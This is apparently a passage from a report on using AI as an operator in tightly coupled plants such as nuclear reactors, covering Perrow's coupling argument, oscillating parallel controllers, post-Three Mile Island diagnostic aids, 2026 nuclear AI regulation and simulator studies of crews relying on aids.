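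If those figures are even roughly right, extra time makes people about ten times more reliable, and machines are more reliable still. But the machines in that comparison do simple things, such as starting a pump when the pressure falls below a set value, and do not have to diagnose anything. The figure of one in 10,000 is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an AI operator would be, since an AI would be most useful after the automatic systems have started and somebody has to work out why they were needed.

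An AI does not suffer from shock, but it can still benefit from the 30-minute waiting period because the evidence also improves during that time. Temperatures settle into trends, and a leak shows up in a second place. An AI that commits itself in the first ten seconds gives up that evidence for no benefit, unless the plant cannot wait.

### Saved time as slack

The best argument that speed loosens coupling is that faster diagnosis leaves more time to check the diagnosis. If an AI can diagnose in ten seconds a fault that takes a crew 15 minutes, the crew can use the remaining time to compare a second instrument, send a technician to look at a valve, or question the AI's explanation before acting on it.

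They can also try something and undo it. At Three Mile Island, closing the block valve was a way to test whether the relief valve was leaking. If the pressure had recovered, the crew would have found the leak. If not, they could have reopened the block valve with little lost.

Room to improvise, like speed, helps make a system loosely coupled. The extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) describe how staff at Three Mile Island kept the coolant circulating with two pumps that were not designed for core cooling or for such intense radiation. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate without pumps.

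An AI that knew every pipe and pump in the plant might find more workarounds like this, and find them sooner. That would loosen the plant's coupling in Perrow's sense, but only where spare equipment exists.

### When several controllers act at once

The opposite argument is that fast automation removes the slack people need to step in. *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, an early 1980s paper by Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues, describes a plant as a hierarchy of control loops. Automatic equipment runs the inner loops, and the operator supervises from outside. Responses come later and less often at higher levels of the hierarchy.

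A program that acts once a second would take 185 actions in the average time the simulator crews needed to respond to the loss of condenser vacuum. Nobody can approve or correct each of those actions. The crew can switch the program off, but they then have to run the plant after 185 actions they haven't followed. If the program made a mistake, its effects will have spread through the plant as fast as those of a correct action.

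Fast controllers can also react to one another. A small calculation shows how this can go wrong even if each controller works well by itself. Suppose a tank should stay at a certain temperature, and x(t) is how many degrees it is above that temperature at step t. A controller corrects the temperature at every step, but its reading is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Here k is the strength of the correction. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above ¼, both roots are complex with magnitude √k, so the temperature swings around its target and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k at each step. The swings die out if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1.

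With k = 0.7, the factor is 0.84 and the tank settles. If a second, identical controller reads the same thermometer and does not allow for the first, each corrects by 0.7 times the old reading, so together they correct by 1.4 times that reading. The factor is then 1.18, and the swings grow. In the table, the tank is at the right temperature one step before step 0 and 10 degrees too hot at step 0. The last column shows the same two controllers if both skip one step after each correction.

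| Step | One controller | Two controllers | Two controllers that skip a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −18 | −4 |
| 4 | −6.1 | −12.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | −3.3 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 30.2 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 2.6 | −30.0 | 0.3 |

At step 2 the tank is already 4 degrees too cold, but both controllers are still acting on the step 1 reading of 10 degrees too hot. They cool the tank again, and it falls to 18 degrees too cold. Each controller is working as its designer tested it, and an engineer who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong.

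Old readings are a large part of the problem. If the two controllers had current readings, the temperature would go 10, −4, 1.6, −0.6 and settle without any waiting. An AI that gets fresher information therefore makes the system easier to control, but acting faster on information that is just as old makes things worse. If the single controller with k = 0.7 acts twice as often, with corrections of the same strength and the same slow thermometer, its readings are two steps old. The highest safe value of k then falls from 1 to about 0.62, so the temperature no longer settles and instead swings by 10, −13, 16 and −18 degrees.

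This is a toy example, and control engineers have long known how to avoid such oscillations. If they know there are two controllers, they can halve the strength of each. The danger is greater when different companies install AI operators in connected systems, or when a worried crew starts correcting the same temperature as the AI. Incidents in financial markets, cloud services and power grids show how often this happens.

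### Spending the slack

If AI does create slack, the system's owner may use it to run the system harder. Perrow's example was shipping, where radar let captains keep up their speed in fog. According to a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow wrote that technical fixes at sea had "simply raised production pressures", making shipping more efficient without reducing its costs to society.

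The collision figures fit this but do not prove it. Phillips reports in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea* that the English Channel area had 60 collisions in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. He thinks radar is quite likely to blame, because it allows sailors to take greater risks. But the number and size of ships also affect the number of collisions, and a count of collisions alone cannot separate more traffic from more risk per voyage.

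The mechanism is easier to see in single cases. In 1956 two ships collided off Nantucket after approaching each other nearly head-on, at relatively high speed in poor visibility. WorkBoat's *Learning from experience part III* calls this a classic "radar-assisted collision", but also attributes it to wrong assumptions and errors of judgement on both ships.

Perrow found something similar on land with trucks whose new brakes were less likely to fail on mountain roads, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents*. The number of accidents did not fall, because drivers who trusted the brakes drove faster to save time and money. Later researchers called this risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behavior until the risk returns to a level they accept. Leveson and her colleagues give a reason for tight coupling that does not depend on drivers or captains. They write in *Beyond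 Normal Accidents* that engineers build tightly coupled systems because such systems often do more and do it more efficiently.

Owners can also use the slack to cut staff. The US National Academies noted that ships had grown larger and more complex while their crews shrank, in some cases to between eight and 12 people. Whether this raised the risk of collision was neither proved nor disproved. A plant with an AI operator could obviously save money by shrinking its control-room crew, but it would lose some of the people who could have used the extra minutes.

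In a nuclear plant, some of the slack is physical. ONR says its 30-minute rule is meant to ensure that safety systems are large enough, for example with enough cooling water that nobody has to start anything by hand early on. If a regulator accepted that an AI could respond in one minute, a designer could argue for a smaller tank. The plant would then rely on the AI instead of the extra water, and would be in trouble whenever the AI failed.

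But owners do not always use up the slack that faster response creates. The separation rules that helped to loosen coupling in air traffic control set a minimum distance between aircraft, so nobody could use all of the improvement to pack them closer together. Slack seems more likely to survive if a rule protects it and the enforcer does not profit from using it up.

### Keeping it

Making the operator wait can protect slack, depending on when the wait occurs. In the tank example, waiting between reading the thermometer and acting on the reading makes things worse, because old readings caused the trouble. The same two controllers settle if they wait after an action until its effect is visible. Waiting before an irreversible action also helps, as long as the AI keeps taking new readings while it waits.

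Another way to stop the temperature swings from growing is to limit how much an AI can change in a given time. If each of the two controllers may move the temperature by at most one degree per step, the excess falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2 degrees, and the temperature then keeps wavering within two degrees of its target. However, the correction takes until step 5, and the controllers could not contain a disturbance that heated the tank by more than two degrees a step. A limit that is safe in ordinary operation may therefore make the controllers too slow in an emergency, when an AI's speed would matter most.

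A third way is to let the AI act quickly only if the action is easy to reverse or safe whatever the diagnosis. ONR makes a similar exception for people. A crane driver may not need the 30 minutes, because the faults are few and clear and the right response is always to stop.

ONR also lets operators start a safety system early, but during the 30 minutes they should not be able to turn down one that is working correctly while the plant's protection signal still calls for it. Such a rule would probably have kept the injection pumps running at Three Mile Island. Under the same rule, an AI could add cooling at once, but could not reduce it until enough time had passed or someone had checked its reasoning.

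These rules still require somebody to know in advance which actions are safe. At Moerdijk, the flare outlet closed automatically to protect the plant, but this trapped the gas.

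## Reactor operator aids since Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required every US nuclear power plant to install a new control room display. Engineers in several countries also tried to build computers that would tell a crew what had gone wrong. Their successes and failures are the longest record of attempts to build computer diagnosis for the kind of system Perrow worried about.

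### The safety parameter display

The Three Mile Island crew in 1979 had to collect readings from panels spread around the room, and most readings each described a single component. NRC staff thought this made readings hard to compare and encouraged the crew to fix on a few of them. The safety parameter display puts the most important readings together on one screen. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes it as a detection aid, so it should show a crew that something is wrong but leave them to work out what the problem is.

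The NRC let each plant choose the readings, as long as they covered five safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the integrity of the reactor's cooling system, control of radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989), in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, explain what this meant in practice. In a pressurized water reactor, no single instrument shows whether water is cooling the core, so the display combines several. One of the most useful figures is the subcooling margin:

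subcooling margin = boiling point at the present pressure − temperature of the water

At a reactor's normal pressure of about 2,250 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 653°F, so reactor water at 600°F has a margin of 53 degrees. If a leak lowers the pressure to 1,600, the boiling point falls to about 605°F and the margin to 5 degrees, although the water is no hotter. With this figure, the crew at Three Mile Island would have had a warning within minutes, while the rising pressurizer level made the reactor seem too full.

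NRC staff wanted the display installed quickly, so they did not ask plants to fit new sensors for it. The display could make existing readings easier to see, but it could not show the position of a valve that had no position sensor. The NRC dealt with one missing measurement separately, by requiring the industry to develop instruments to detect the water level in pressurized water reactors.

Between 1984 and 1987 NRC staff reviewed the displays at 57 reactors. Lapinsky and colleagues report how many met each of the main requirements.

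| Requirement | Reactors that met it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Concise display | 37 |
| Enough readings to cover the five safety functions | 25 |
| Continuous display, or an alert when something changed | 21 |
| Adequate procedures and training | 21 |
| Reliable system | 12 |
| Design that fully took account of the people using it | 12 |

The staff estimated that about three-quarters of US plants still had no fully operational display, more than five years after the NRC had called for prompt installation.

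About 30 percent of the systems froze frequently. Heavy use often triggered the freezes, for example just after a reactor shut down, when a crew would most want the display. Nine systems showed wrong information that could mislead operators. Some showed open valves as shut. Some had a leak alarm that was always lit because the programmers had not allowed for the coolant that normally goes to the pump seals. At one plant, a main user of the display thought a certain color meant that the computer had too few valid readings, when it meant that a safety function was in danger. Several plants told their operators not to use the display.

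Some of the errors came from simple arithmetic on bad data. Suppose a computer averages the readings from three pressure gauges and sounds an alarm when the average falls to 1,900 pounds per square inch. If one gauge is stuck at 3,000, the true pressure has to fall to 1,350 before the alarm sounds, because (3,000 + 1,350 + 1,350) ÷ 3 = 1,900. The better systems first compared the gauges with one another and ignored any that disagreed.

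Modern computers would prevent much of the freezing, and the status report describes an industry still learning to write this kind of software. But the display only had the simple task of collecting readings and comparing them with limits. An AI operator would depend on the same kinds of sensors, and a crew might find it harder to notice a bad input behind the AI's fluent diagnosis than a wrong number on a screen.

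### Causes and consequences worked out in advance

Disturbance analysis systems were more ambitious because they were meant to identify the fault. The idea predates the accident. W. Bastl of GRS, a German reactor safety organization, said at a meeting in Munich in December 1979 that the basic methods for helping operators had existed by 1976. GRS's *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980) collects the papers from that meeting, including one on the use of the German system, STAR, at the Grafenrheinfeld plant in Bavaria. American engineers were developing a similar system, the disturbance analysis and surveillance system (DASS).

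To build such a system, analysts pick a fault and work out what it would cause, what those effects would cause in turn, and which readings would reveal each step. They store the result as a cause-consequence tree. When the plant is running, a program checks the readings against the stored trees. If several steps in one tree match, the program reports the earliest one as the cause and follows the tree forwards to predict what will happen next.

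A simplified tree for Three Mile Island might begin with the loss of feedwater, which raises the reactor's pressure and opens the relief valve. The tree would then split into two branches. In one, the valve closes and the pressure steadies. In the other, the valve sticks open, the pressure keeps falling, the pipe below the valve stays hot and water collects in the containment sump. A program with this tree could have identified the stuck valve long before the crew did, if the analysts had programmed it to check the pipe and the sump instead of the misleading lamp.

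But the program can only give answers that are in its trees. If the real sequence is not there, at best it reports that nothing matches, and at worst it reports the closest match, much as the crew did.

Adding more trees does not solve this, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. A plant with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At one hour per set of three, an analyst would need about 83,000 years of full-time work. Most combinations would be harmless, and where two faults do not affect each other, the program can match two trees at once. The problem is faults that change or hide the signs of others. Analysts would have to know which faults do this before they could decide which combinations to study, and Perrow argues that they often don't.

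The NRC considered requiring disturbance analysis systems. Its staff assumed that the systems would reduce operator errors by 2 percent and help crews head off some disturbances that took more than about 30 minutes to develop. For pressurized water reactors, they estimated 4.63 such disturbances per reactor per year. They assumed that crews could respond to 80 percent of these and that a quarter of the responses would prevent a shutdown, avoiding about 0.93 shutdowns per reactor per year. They estimated that the systems would cost the industry about $360 million and save it about $870 million in replacement electricity.

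Even so, the staff decided against a requirement. They thought the safety benefit was too uncertain. The estimate of that benefit combined the 2 percent with the expected drop in disturbances, and both rested on the staff's assumptions. They also thought that saving utilities money was not a reason for a safety regulator to impose a requirement, and said that the effects of such systems on operators' performance needed study. The NRC moved the issue into its research program in 1988 and closed it in 1995, after a joint project with the industry's Electric Power Research Institute had produced guidelines for checking expert systems.

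### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Meanwhile, plants were rewriting their emergency procedures so that a crew could protect the core without knowing what was wrong. The older procedures required the crew to decide which accident was happening and then follow the instructions for it. Under the new ones, called symptom-based or function-oriented, the crew keeps checking whether each safety function is working and uses whatever means it has to restore any that is failing.

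In boiling water reactors, for example, the guidelines tie the operators' main actions to the water level in the reactor vessel, because analyses by General Electric, which designed these reactors, show that fuel damage is unlikely while water covers at least two-thirds of the core. If the level is too low, the crew adds water whatever the cause, which they can look for afterwards.

This avoids the problem that defeated the cause-consequence trees. Faults may combine in millions of ways, but they can threaten the core only by disrupting one of a handful of functions, so the crew need to understand only those functions. The approach also creates slack, since a crew that has restored cooling has hours instead of minutes to diagnose the fault. It needed no artificial intelligence, and it seems to me the most important improvement in the record.

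Symptom-based procedures depend on choosing the right symptom. The crew at Three Mile Island also responded to a symptom, the pressurizer level, and it led them to cut off the water. The newer guidelines for pressurized water reactors use the subcooling margin as a main test of core cooling, which would have shown the crew that they needed to keep pumping.

Some faults also need a specific response. If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, reactor water leaks into the steam system, and pumping more water into the reactor can increase the leak. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it. Emergency guidelines for many pressurized water reactors therefore include instructions for particular accidents alongside the function-based ones.

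The approach is also harder to copy outside the nuclear industry. Engineers have studied reactors long enough to list the functions that protect the core. At Moerdijk, nobody knew that the catalyst could react with ethylbenzene, so a list of safety functions might have left out the one that mattered. An AI operator in a chemical plant could rely less on such a list, though keeping pressure and temperature within limits would still be a sensible start.

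### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that reasons with rules and facts that specialists have written down. In the 1980s many researchers hoped that expert systems would allow more flexible diagnosis than fixed trees. *REACTOR* (Nelson 1982) describes an early example that the company EG&G Idaho was developing for accidents in pressurized water reactors. Nelson compared the operating crew to a doctor, who has little to do in normal times but must diagnose and treat quickly in an emergency.

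REACTOR used two strategies. The event-oriented strategy compared the plant's readings with the patterns of known accidents. The function-oriented strategy, which did not need a matching pattern, checked the safety functions and looked for a way to restore any that were failing. It used response trees, which set out the combinations of pumps, valves, power supplies and water sources that could perform a function. If one pump had failed, the program could rule out every combination that included it and suggest another.

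A response tree is much easier to complete than a set of cause-consequence trees, because a plant's drawings show its pumps and pipes but not its possible accidents. But the program still needs correct information about which equipment works. At Three Mile Island, the emergency feedwater pumps were running while closed valves blocked their water. A response tree that checked only the pumps would have counted that route as available. Nelson's paper left the validation of REACTOR to future work.

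*CATALisp*, a system developed at Texas A&M University in the late 1980s, was designed to diagnose several failures at once. One knowledge base held a tree of patterns for identifying disturbances, which let the program move from a broad type of fault to a more specific one. The other held a qualitative model of a nuclear plant, which described how quantities affect one another without using exact numbers. The program used both to assign a level of confidence to each possible explanation.

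In principle, the model could help with combinations that nobody had stored. But a purely qualitative model works poorly when two effects oppose each other. At Three Mile Island, the leak tended to lower the pressurizer level and the boiling tended to raise it, and such a model can't determine which effect is larger. Later simulation-based systems address this problem by calculating the numbers.

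Woods, Pople and Roth built the Cognitive Environment Simulation for the NRC to predict mistakes that operators might make, so that risk analysts could account for them (*The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, 1990). It was not meant to advise crews, but it is the closest of this group to an artificial operator. It monitored a simulated plant, detected unexpected behavior, formed hypotheses to explain it, and decided what to do. A person then entered its decisions into the plant simulator.

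The researchers tested the program on ruptured steam generator tubes, for which they had records of real crews' behavior. They ran a textbook rupture, then a harder incident that added a loss of outside power and a broken seal. They ran the harder one twice, giving the program refined knowledge of the plant in one run and naive knowledge in the other. Changing the knowledge or the difficulty changed the program's behavior in plausible ways. This fits the view that part of the limit is in what an operator knows, but plausibility is a weak test, and the researchers acknowledged that the system needed to handle a wider range of events.

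The simulation could detect when its current explanation did not account for everything, the kind of gap that the crew at Three Mile Island failed to act on. But it drew its explanations from a stored hierarchy of diagnoses, so although it might have detected that an accident was unfamiliar, it could not have identified it.

### Why so few diagnostic aids were adopted

In *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984) reviewed twelve of the many available aids for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, choosing those that did more than rearrange existing data. The twelve included STAR and a version of DASS. Others filtered alarms, diagnosed the cause of several alarms at once or prompted the crew through a procedure. Rouse and colleagues asked developers, manufacturers and users about each aid's design, performance, testing and working status.

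They found that designers used inconsistent terms and sometimes made "rather sweeping claims". To compare the aids, they worked out which of an operator's decisions each one supported, such as seeking information, explaining a situation or planning a response. They then proposed judging an aid by whether operators could understand its messages. This is a useful test, but an aid could pass it and still give the wrong diagnosis. The twelve aids are therefore much better evidence of how much designers were attempting than of how often their systems were right.

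Five years later the Halden Reactor Project, an international research center in Norway, had one of the largest collections of operator aids. *Report of Foreign Travel of H. E. Knee* (Knee, 1989) lists eight systems there, including an alarm filter, an expert system called Diskett that diagnosed alarms, and a program that compared equipment's behavior with a model to detect faults early. None of this work had reached the control room of Halden's own reactor, but that reactor has no turbines and the researchers were designing for power plants. The one gap in the collection was help with planning what to do during a disturbance.

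The diagnostic aids were hard to adopt partly because they were expensive to build and hard to maintain. Diskett took about four person-years to reach the form that Knee saw, and a program that guided crews through procedures took about nine. Staff also have to update such a program whenever the plant changes. The status report on safety displays describes a few systems in which removing one failed sensor from the calculations required new computer chips. That could take months, and the display showed bad data in the meantime.

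Validation was even harder, because nobody can test a diagnostic program on every possible accident. Halden ran only one or two experiments a year, and had one full-time psychologist and a pool of about 18 operators, all from its own reactor.

The NRC made the safety display easier to license by dropping an early requirement that the display or a backup meet the electrical standards for safety equipment. In return, crews had to be able to manage without the display. Lapinsky and colleagues write that operators should not act on the display alone. Under the same rule, a diagnostic aid could advise a crew, but a plant's safety case could not rely on it.

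Operators trusted some aids too little and others too much. In the US plants with unreliable displays, crews learned to distrust them. In experiments at Halden, operators were "blindly relying" on Diskett's diagnosis, and staff there suggested better training as a remedy. Researchers have since studied this in more detail in experiments with crews.

Plants did accept computers that act on the reactor. GRS's proceedings describe Canadian reactors in which digital computers controlled normal operation, with a second computer ready to take over, and French reactors whose protection system used four independent computers. These computers did narrow jobs that engineers could specify and test in advance. Utilities and regulators seem to have been more wary of open-ended diagnosis than of automation in general, which helps to explain their caution about AI.

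### AI in nuclear plants in 2026

The AI tools that US plants are adopting mostly help staff find information or plan ahead. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), which develops AI for the nuclear industry, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant was available to plants across North America. Staff can ask it questions in plain language, and it answers with citations to industry documents. It can also search the industry's records of past incidents by meaning instead of by keyword. The company is still developing a troubleshooting module and plans to pilot it later in 2026. Its chief executive told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that the aim was to help workers do more, not to replace them.

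Searching past incidents could be more valuable for safety than it sounds, as the neglected warning from Davis-Besse suggests. However, Atomic Canyon's announcement gives no accuracy figures and is not an independent assessment of the product.

Another tool forecasts how close the fuel in boiling water reactors will come to its thermal limits. Two large US utilities worked on it with the company Blue Wave AI Labs. It received an award from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference*. Both tools leave the reactor's controls to people and conventional automation.

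US regulators have not written separate rules for AI in reactor control. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports a senior NRC data scientist as saying that existing regulations are flexible enough to cover many new uses. An opinion article, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, objects that the NRC calls its rules sufficient while admitting that none of them deal specifically with AI. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the general rules on safety equipment still apply to any AI that a plant wants to use for a safety function.

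Those rules are difficult for AI to satisfy because safety analyses need failure probabilities. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators wrote in a joint paper on AI that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" (quoted in FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*). The NRC's 1982 assessment had at least rough failure rates for operators and simple automatic controls, but regulators accept no comparable number for an AI operator.

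The regulators suggest using conventional systems to restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, and dividing the AI into small modules with clear functions so that a fault in one does not spread. A conventional controller could, for example, enforce ONR's rule against turning down a safety system too early. Such limits would reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, but they would also stop the AI from doing anything its designers had not judged safe in advance, including an unusual action that would have been right.

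The NRC has also looked for places where its existing guidance does not fit AI, and found eight types of possible gap. One is guidance that implicitly assumes a person will take certain actions. Another is guidance on clean air and low radiation in control rooms, which exists to protect the people inside. If a plant ran without those people, the guidance might need to protect the equipment instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

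That possibility is still some way off for commercial plants, but regulators and researchers are preparing for it. The NRC's project plan for AI includes developing a regulatory framework for autonomous operation. POWER (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chip company NVIDIA on a first demonstration of a reactor run autonomously by AI.

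## Experiments with crews and diagnostic aids

How well a diagnostic aid works depends on its accuracy and on how people use it. They may misread it, ignore it or stop thinking once they have its answer, and some operators at Halden relied blindly on Diskett's diagnosis. Researchers have tested aids with operators in simulators since 1980, but most of the experiments are small because licensed crews are scarce and simulator time is expensive. Some of the most realistic ones had no comparison group.

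### The safety panels of 1980 and 1981

*Evaluation of safety parameter display concepts* describes an early test that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran with Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, while engineers were still designing the safety parameter display. Licensed operators who had come to a simulator for retraining faced seven simulated accidents, and the researchers tried two prototype panels. Dick (1983) reproduces Westinghouse's analysis in *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process*. Westinghouse had an interest in the results because one prototype followed its own design.

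The researchers traced each crew's decisions through four stages: detecting a problem, interpreting it, acting on it and checking the result. They did not statistically compare crews with and without a panel, because the retraining program restricted the experiment and crews responded to the same accident in different ways.

The crews had little trouble detecting the first failure. They struggled with the next problem, either another equipment failure or a mistake of their own, usually because they had poor information about the effects of their last action. When they misjudged the state of the plant or carried out an action badly, they generally did not correct the error before the test ended. The corrections that did occur generally came from the instructor or took up to eight minutes. These results exclude errors that crews corrected with the help of Westinghouse's panel, so they somewhat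 understate the crews' ability to recover.

The crew at Three Mile Island likewise recognized the shutdown at once but then held on to a wrong explanation of what followed. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) call this fixation or cognitive lockup, and argue that detecting and recovering from errors is as important as preventing them. If they are right, an aid that only identifies the first fault helps crews with what they already do well.

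The panels were useful when they were easy to read. Operators did not get what they needed from almost 30 percent of consultations. Of the two prototypes, Westinghouse's accounted for 63 percent of all consultations and over 80 percent of the successful ones. This implies that about one consultation in ten failed on the Westinghouse panel and about six in ten on the other.

The weaker panel updated its data only every 30 seconds and took 10 seconds to show each display. Its graphs could have helped operators work out whether the pressure was falling because a relief valve had opened, but their logarithmic scales hid the peaks and dips. For example, a fall from 2,250 to 1,900 pounds per square inch takes up less than 4 percent of the height of a logarithmic axis from 100 to 10,000, compared with 35 percent of an ordinary axis from 1,500 to 2,500.

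The best successes came after a crew had already acted, when the Westinghouse panel helped them catch problems with something they thought they had settled. In one simulated rupture of a steam generator tube, the crew had isolated the damaged generator. An operator then started another feedwater pump to raise the water level in the healthy generators, but water also began flowing into the damaged one. The supervisor noticed this with the help of the panel. In another test, an operator confused a narrow-range gauge with a wide-range one and reported that the damaged generator was empty. A colleague discovered the mistake on the panel.

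### An extra display that lowered performance

Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, tested 20 people who were or had been certified to operate a research reactor at Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. Each worked alone at a simulator, controlling the plant from a touch-screen panel. Sixteen also had one of four types of safety display, and the other four had only the control panel. All 20 tried to control the same six faults, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater.

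Two examiners who licensed operators classified every action. A helpful action earned 3 points if it was part of the standard response and 2 if it was not. An ineffective action lost 1 point, and a harmful one lost 2 or 3. The score was the sum of these points.

| What the operator had | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel only | 93.7 | 69.9 |
| Control panel and bar chart | 70.0 | 46.0 |
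| Control panel and meters | 48.5 | 74.8 |
| Control panel and pressure-temperature map | 42.0 | 23.2 |
| Control panel and star-shaped chart | 40.0 | 27.7 |

The groups with an extra display averaged 50, which differed significantly from the control-panel group's average at the 5 percent level. But the scores varied widely, and each group had only four people. Because the score adds up actions, operators can also raise it simply by doing more.

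The plant readings differed much less, so the extra displays seem to have changed what operators did more than what happened to the plant. In one of the six faults, operators without an extra display kept the reactor's power closer to its limits. In another, operators with the pressure-temperature map were slightly better than those with the other three displays at keeping the temperature of the water leaving the core within limits. No other differences were significant.

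Blackman and Gilmore advised caution because their control panel was itself a kind of safety display, with all the necessary readings and controls on one screen, unlike any control room of the time. They thought the lower scores most likely came from operators having to divide their attention between two screens, although training and unfamiliarity with the displays could also have contributed. They concluded that safety displays need thorough testing in operation before anyone relies on them.

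The experiment is therefore weak evidence against safety displays in real control rooms, but it shows that an aid can take up a crew's attention even when all its information is correct. An AI that adds a stream of messages to a well-organized control room could have the same effect.

### What crews worked out beyond the procedures

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied whether crews with the newer emergency procedures still needed to diagnose faults. During regular retraining at two plants, up to 11 crews from each plant, with four or five people in each crew, went through two simulated emergencies, which gave 38 cases. The two plants ran different versions of each emergency. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for useful things they did that no step in the procedures had told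 them to do.

In the first emergency, reactor water leaked into the system that cools the core after a shutdown. One plant's procedures required crews to find and isolate the leak but included no steps for doing so. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the sequence of steps did not always lead crews to it, and the procedure did not cover a second leak into another cooling system. Most crews used piping diagrams and alarm printouts to look for the leaks. They also had to keep moving through the procedures to reach the one for cooling and depressurizing the plant, and balancing the two was among the hardest parts of the exercise.

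The second emergency resembled Three Mile Island. The plant lost its feedwater, and a relief valve on the pressurizer leaked. The procedures did not cover how to identify the leak. The crews' efforts to restore feedwater were cooling the reactor, which could also explain the falling pressure. To identify the leak, they had to notice that the cooling did not account for the whole drop, and most crews did.

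At one plant, feedwater then came back, and the procedures returned crews to an earlier set of steps. Some of those steps would have undone the recovery and cut off the cooling again. Most crews noticed this and skipped them. But two crews attributed the symptoms of the leak to the cooling, at least at first, and decided against starting an emergency system that the procedures called for.

Crews were worse at choosing between safety goals. At the other plant, starting the emergency system would have dealt with the effects of the leak but might have delayed the return of feedwater. Most crews did not realize that the procedures left this decision to them, and few considered the tradeoff. Most let conditions get worse until the procedures gave explicit instructions.

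In each of the four versions, at least one crew, or about 10 percent, had difficulty identifying the source of the problem and responding to it. Crews had similar training and the same procedures and instruments, but they differed in how actively they looked for one explanation that covered all the symptoms. This supports the view that part of the limit is in the operator's mind, and a tireless program might help with that part. It also shows a weakness in procedures that avoid diagnosis, because a crew still needs to understand the situation well enough to know when the next step is wrong.

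In an earlier small study, researchers gave the two versions of the leak emergency to crews of training instructors and to the Cognitive Environment Simulation, the artificial operator that Woods, Pople and Roth built. According to Roth and colleagues, both considered the same evidence and reasoned in similar ways, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed their implications more thoroughly. The instructors mostly did what the procedures called for, and did most of their diagnosing when the procedures left them time. The comparison involved only one type of emergency and no regular crews, but it suggests a useful division of work in which the program diagnoses causes while people carry out the procedures.

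### Advice from expert systems

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute originally developed Halden's expert system, whose name also appears as DISKET. In spring 1991, Halden tested it on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System Developed for the Nuclear Industry* reports that operators diagnosed disturbances better with DISKET than without it. Operators using DISKET followed a direct, narrow search path, while the others searched more broadly and with less focus.

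A narrow search saves time if the program is right about where to look, but if the program is wrong, the operator is less likely to see the reading that would reveal the mistake. Users probably both diagnosed better and searched more narrowly because they trusted the program's guidance on where to look.

Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, were concerned that an aid might leave operators with too little to think about, if they only had to follow its advice, or too much, if they had to understand and check one more system. They built a program that monitored a simulated nuclear plant and inferred the causes and consequences of faults, then compared operators who used it with a control group that had a model of an ordinary control room. The aided operators did better with malfunctions caused by several failures at once and with malfunctions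 they had not practised in training.

This is the most encouraging result for an AI operator, because Perrow worried about multiple and unfamiliar failures. However, the program's builders may have anticipated a fault that the operators have not practised. The experiment shows that an aid can pass its builders' knowledge on to people who lack it. It does not show what operators do when a fault lies outside the program's knowledge, which would be closer to a novel failure combination.

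Operators can also benefit from an aid that only supplies information. In *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid in performance of a fault diagnosis task*, a simple help facility that made up for operators' lack of knowledge about the system raised the share of correctly solved problems from 62 to 89 percent. Operators with a background in electrical engineering gained as much as those with a background in mechanical engineering. Information about how a system works remains useful for faults that nobody has listed, as long as the system still behaves as described.

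### When the program does not know the fault

A program with expert knowledge in one area can fail badly just outside it, often without any sign that it has left the area, a weakness researchers call brittleness. In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied technicians who used an expert system to troubleshoot an electromechanical device. The designers intended the program to solve the problem while the technicians supplied data and carried out its instructions. This arrangement worked poorly when something unexpected happened, such as a mistaken entry or a condition the designers had not foreseen. Technicians who formed their own ideas and steered the program back on track did better than those who passively followed it.

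One remedy is to have the person do the analysis first and the program check it. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested this in 1995 with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood. One version of their program did part of the analysis for the user. The other, a critic, left the analysis to the user and displayed a warning when a step or conclusion conflicted with its rules. On a case that the program's knowledge did not cover properly, people using the critic did better than those using the first version.

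A critic does not save a control room crew any time. If a leak leaves five minutes for the response, a crew that must make its own diagnosis before the program comments may run out of time. The crew must also be able to make a first diagnosis. Critics therefore suit slow, difficult events better than fast ones, and the accident at Three Mile Island was slow enough for one to help.

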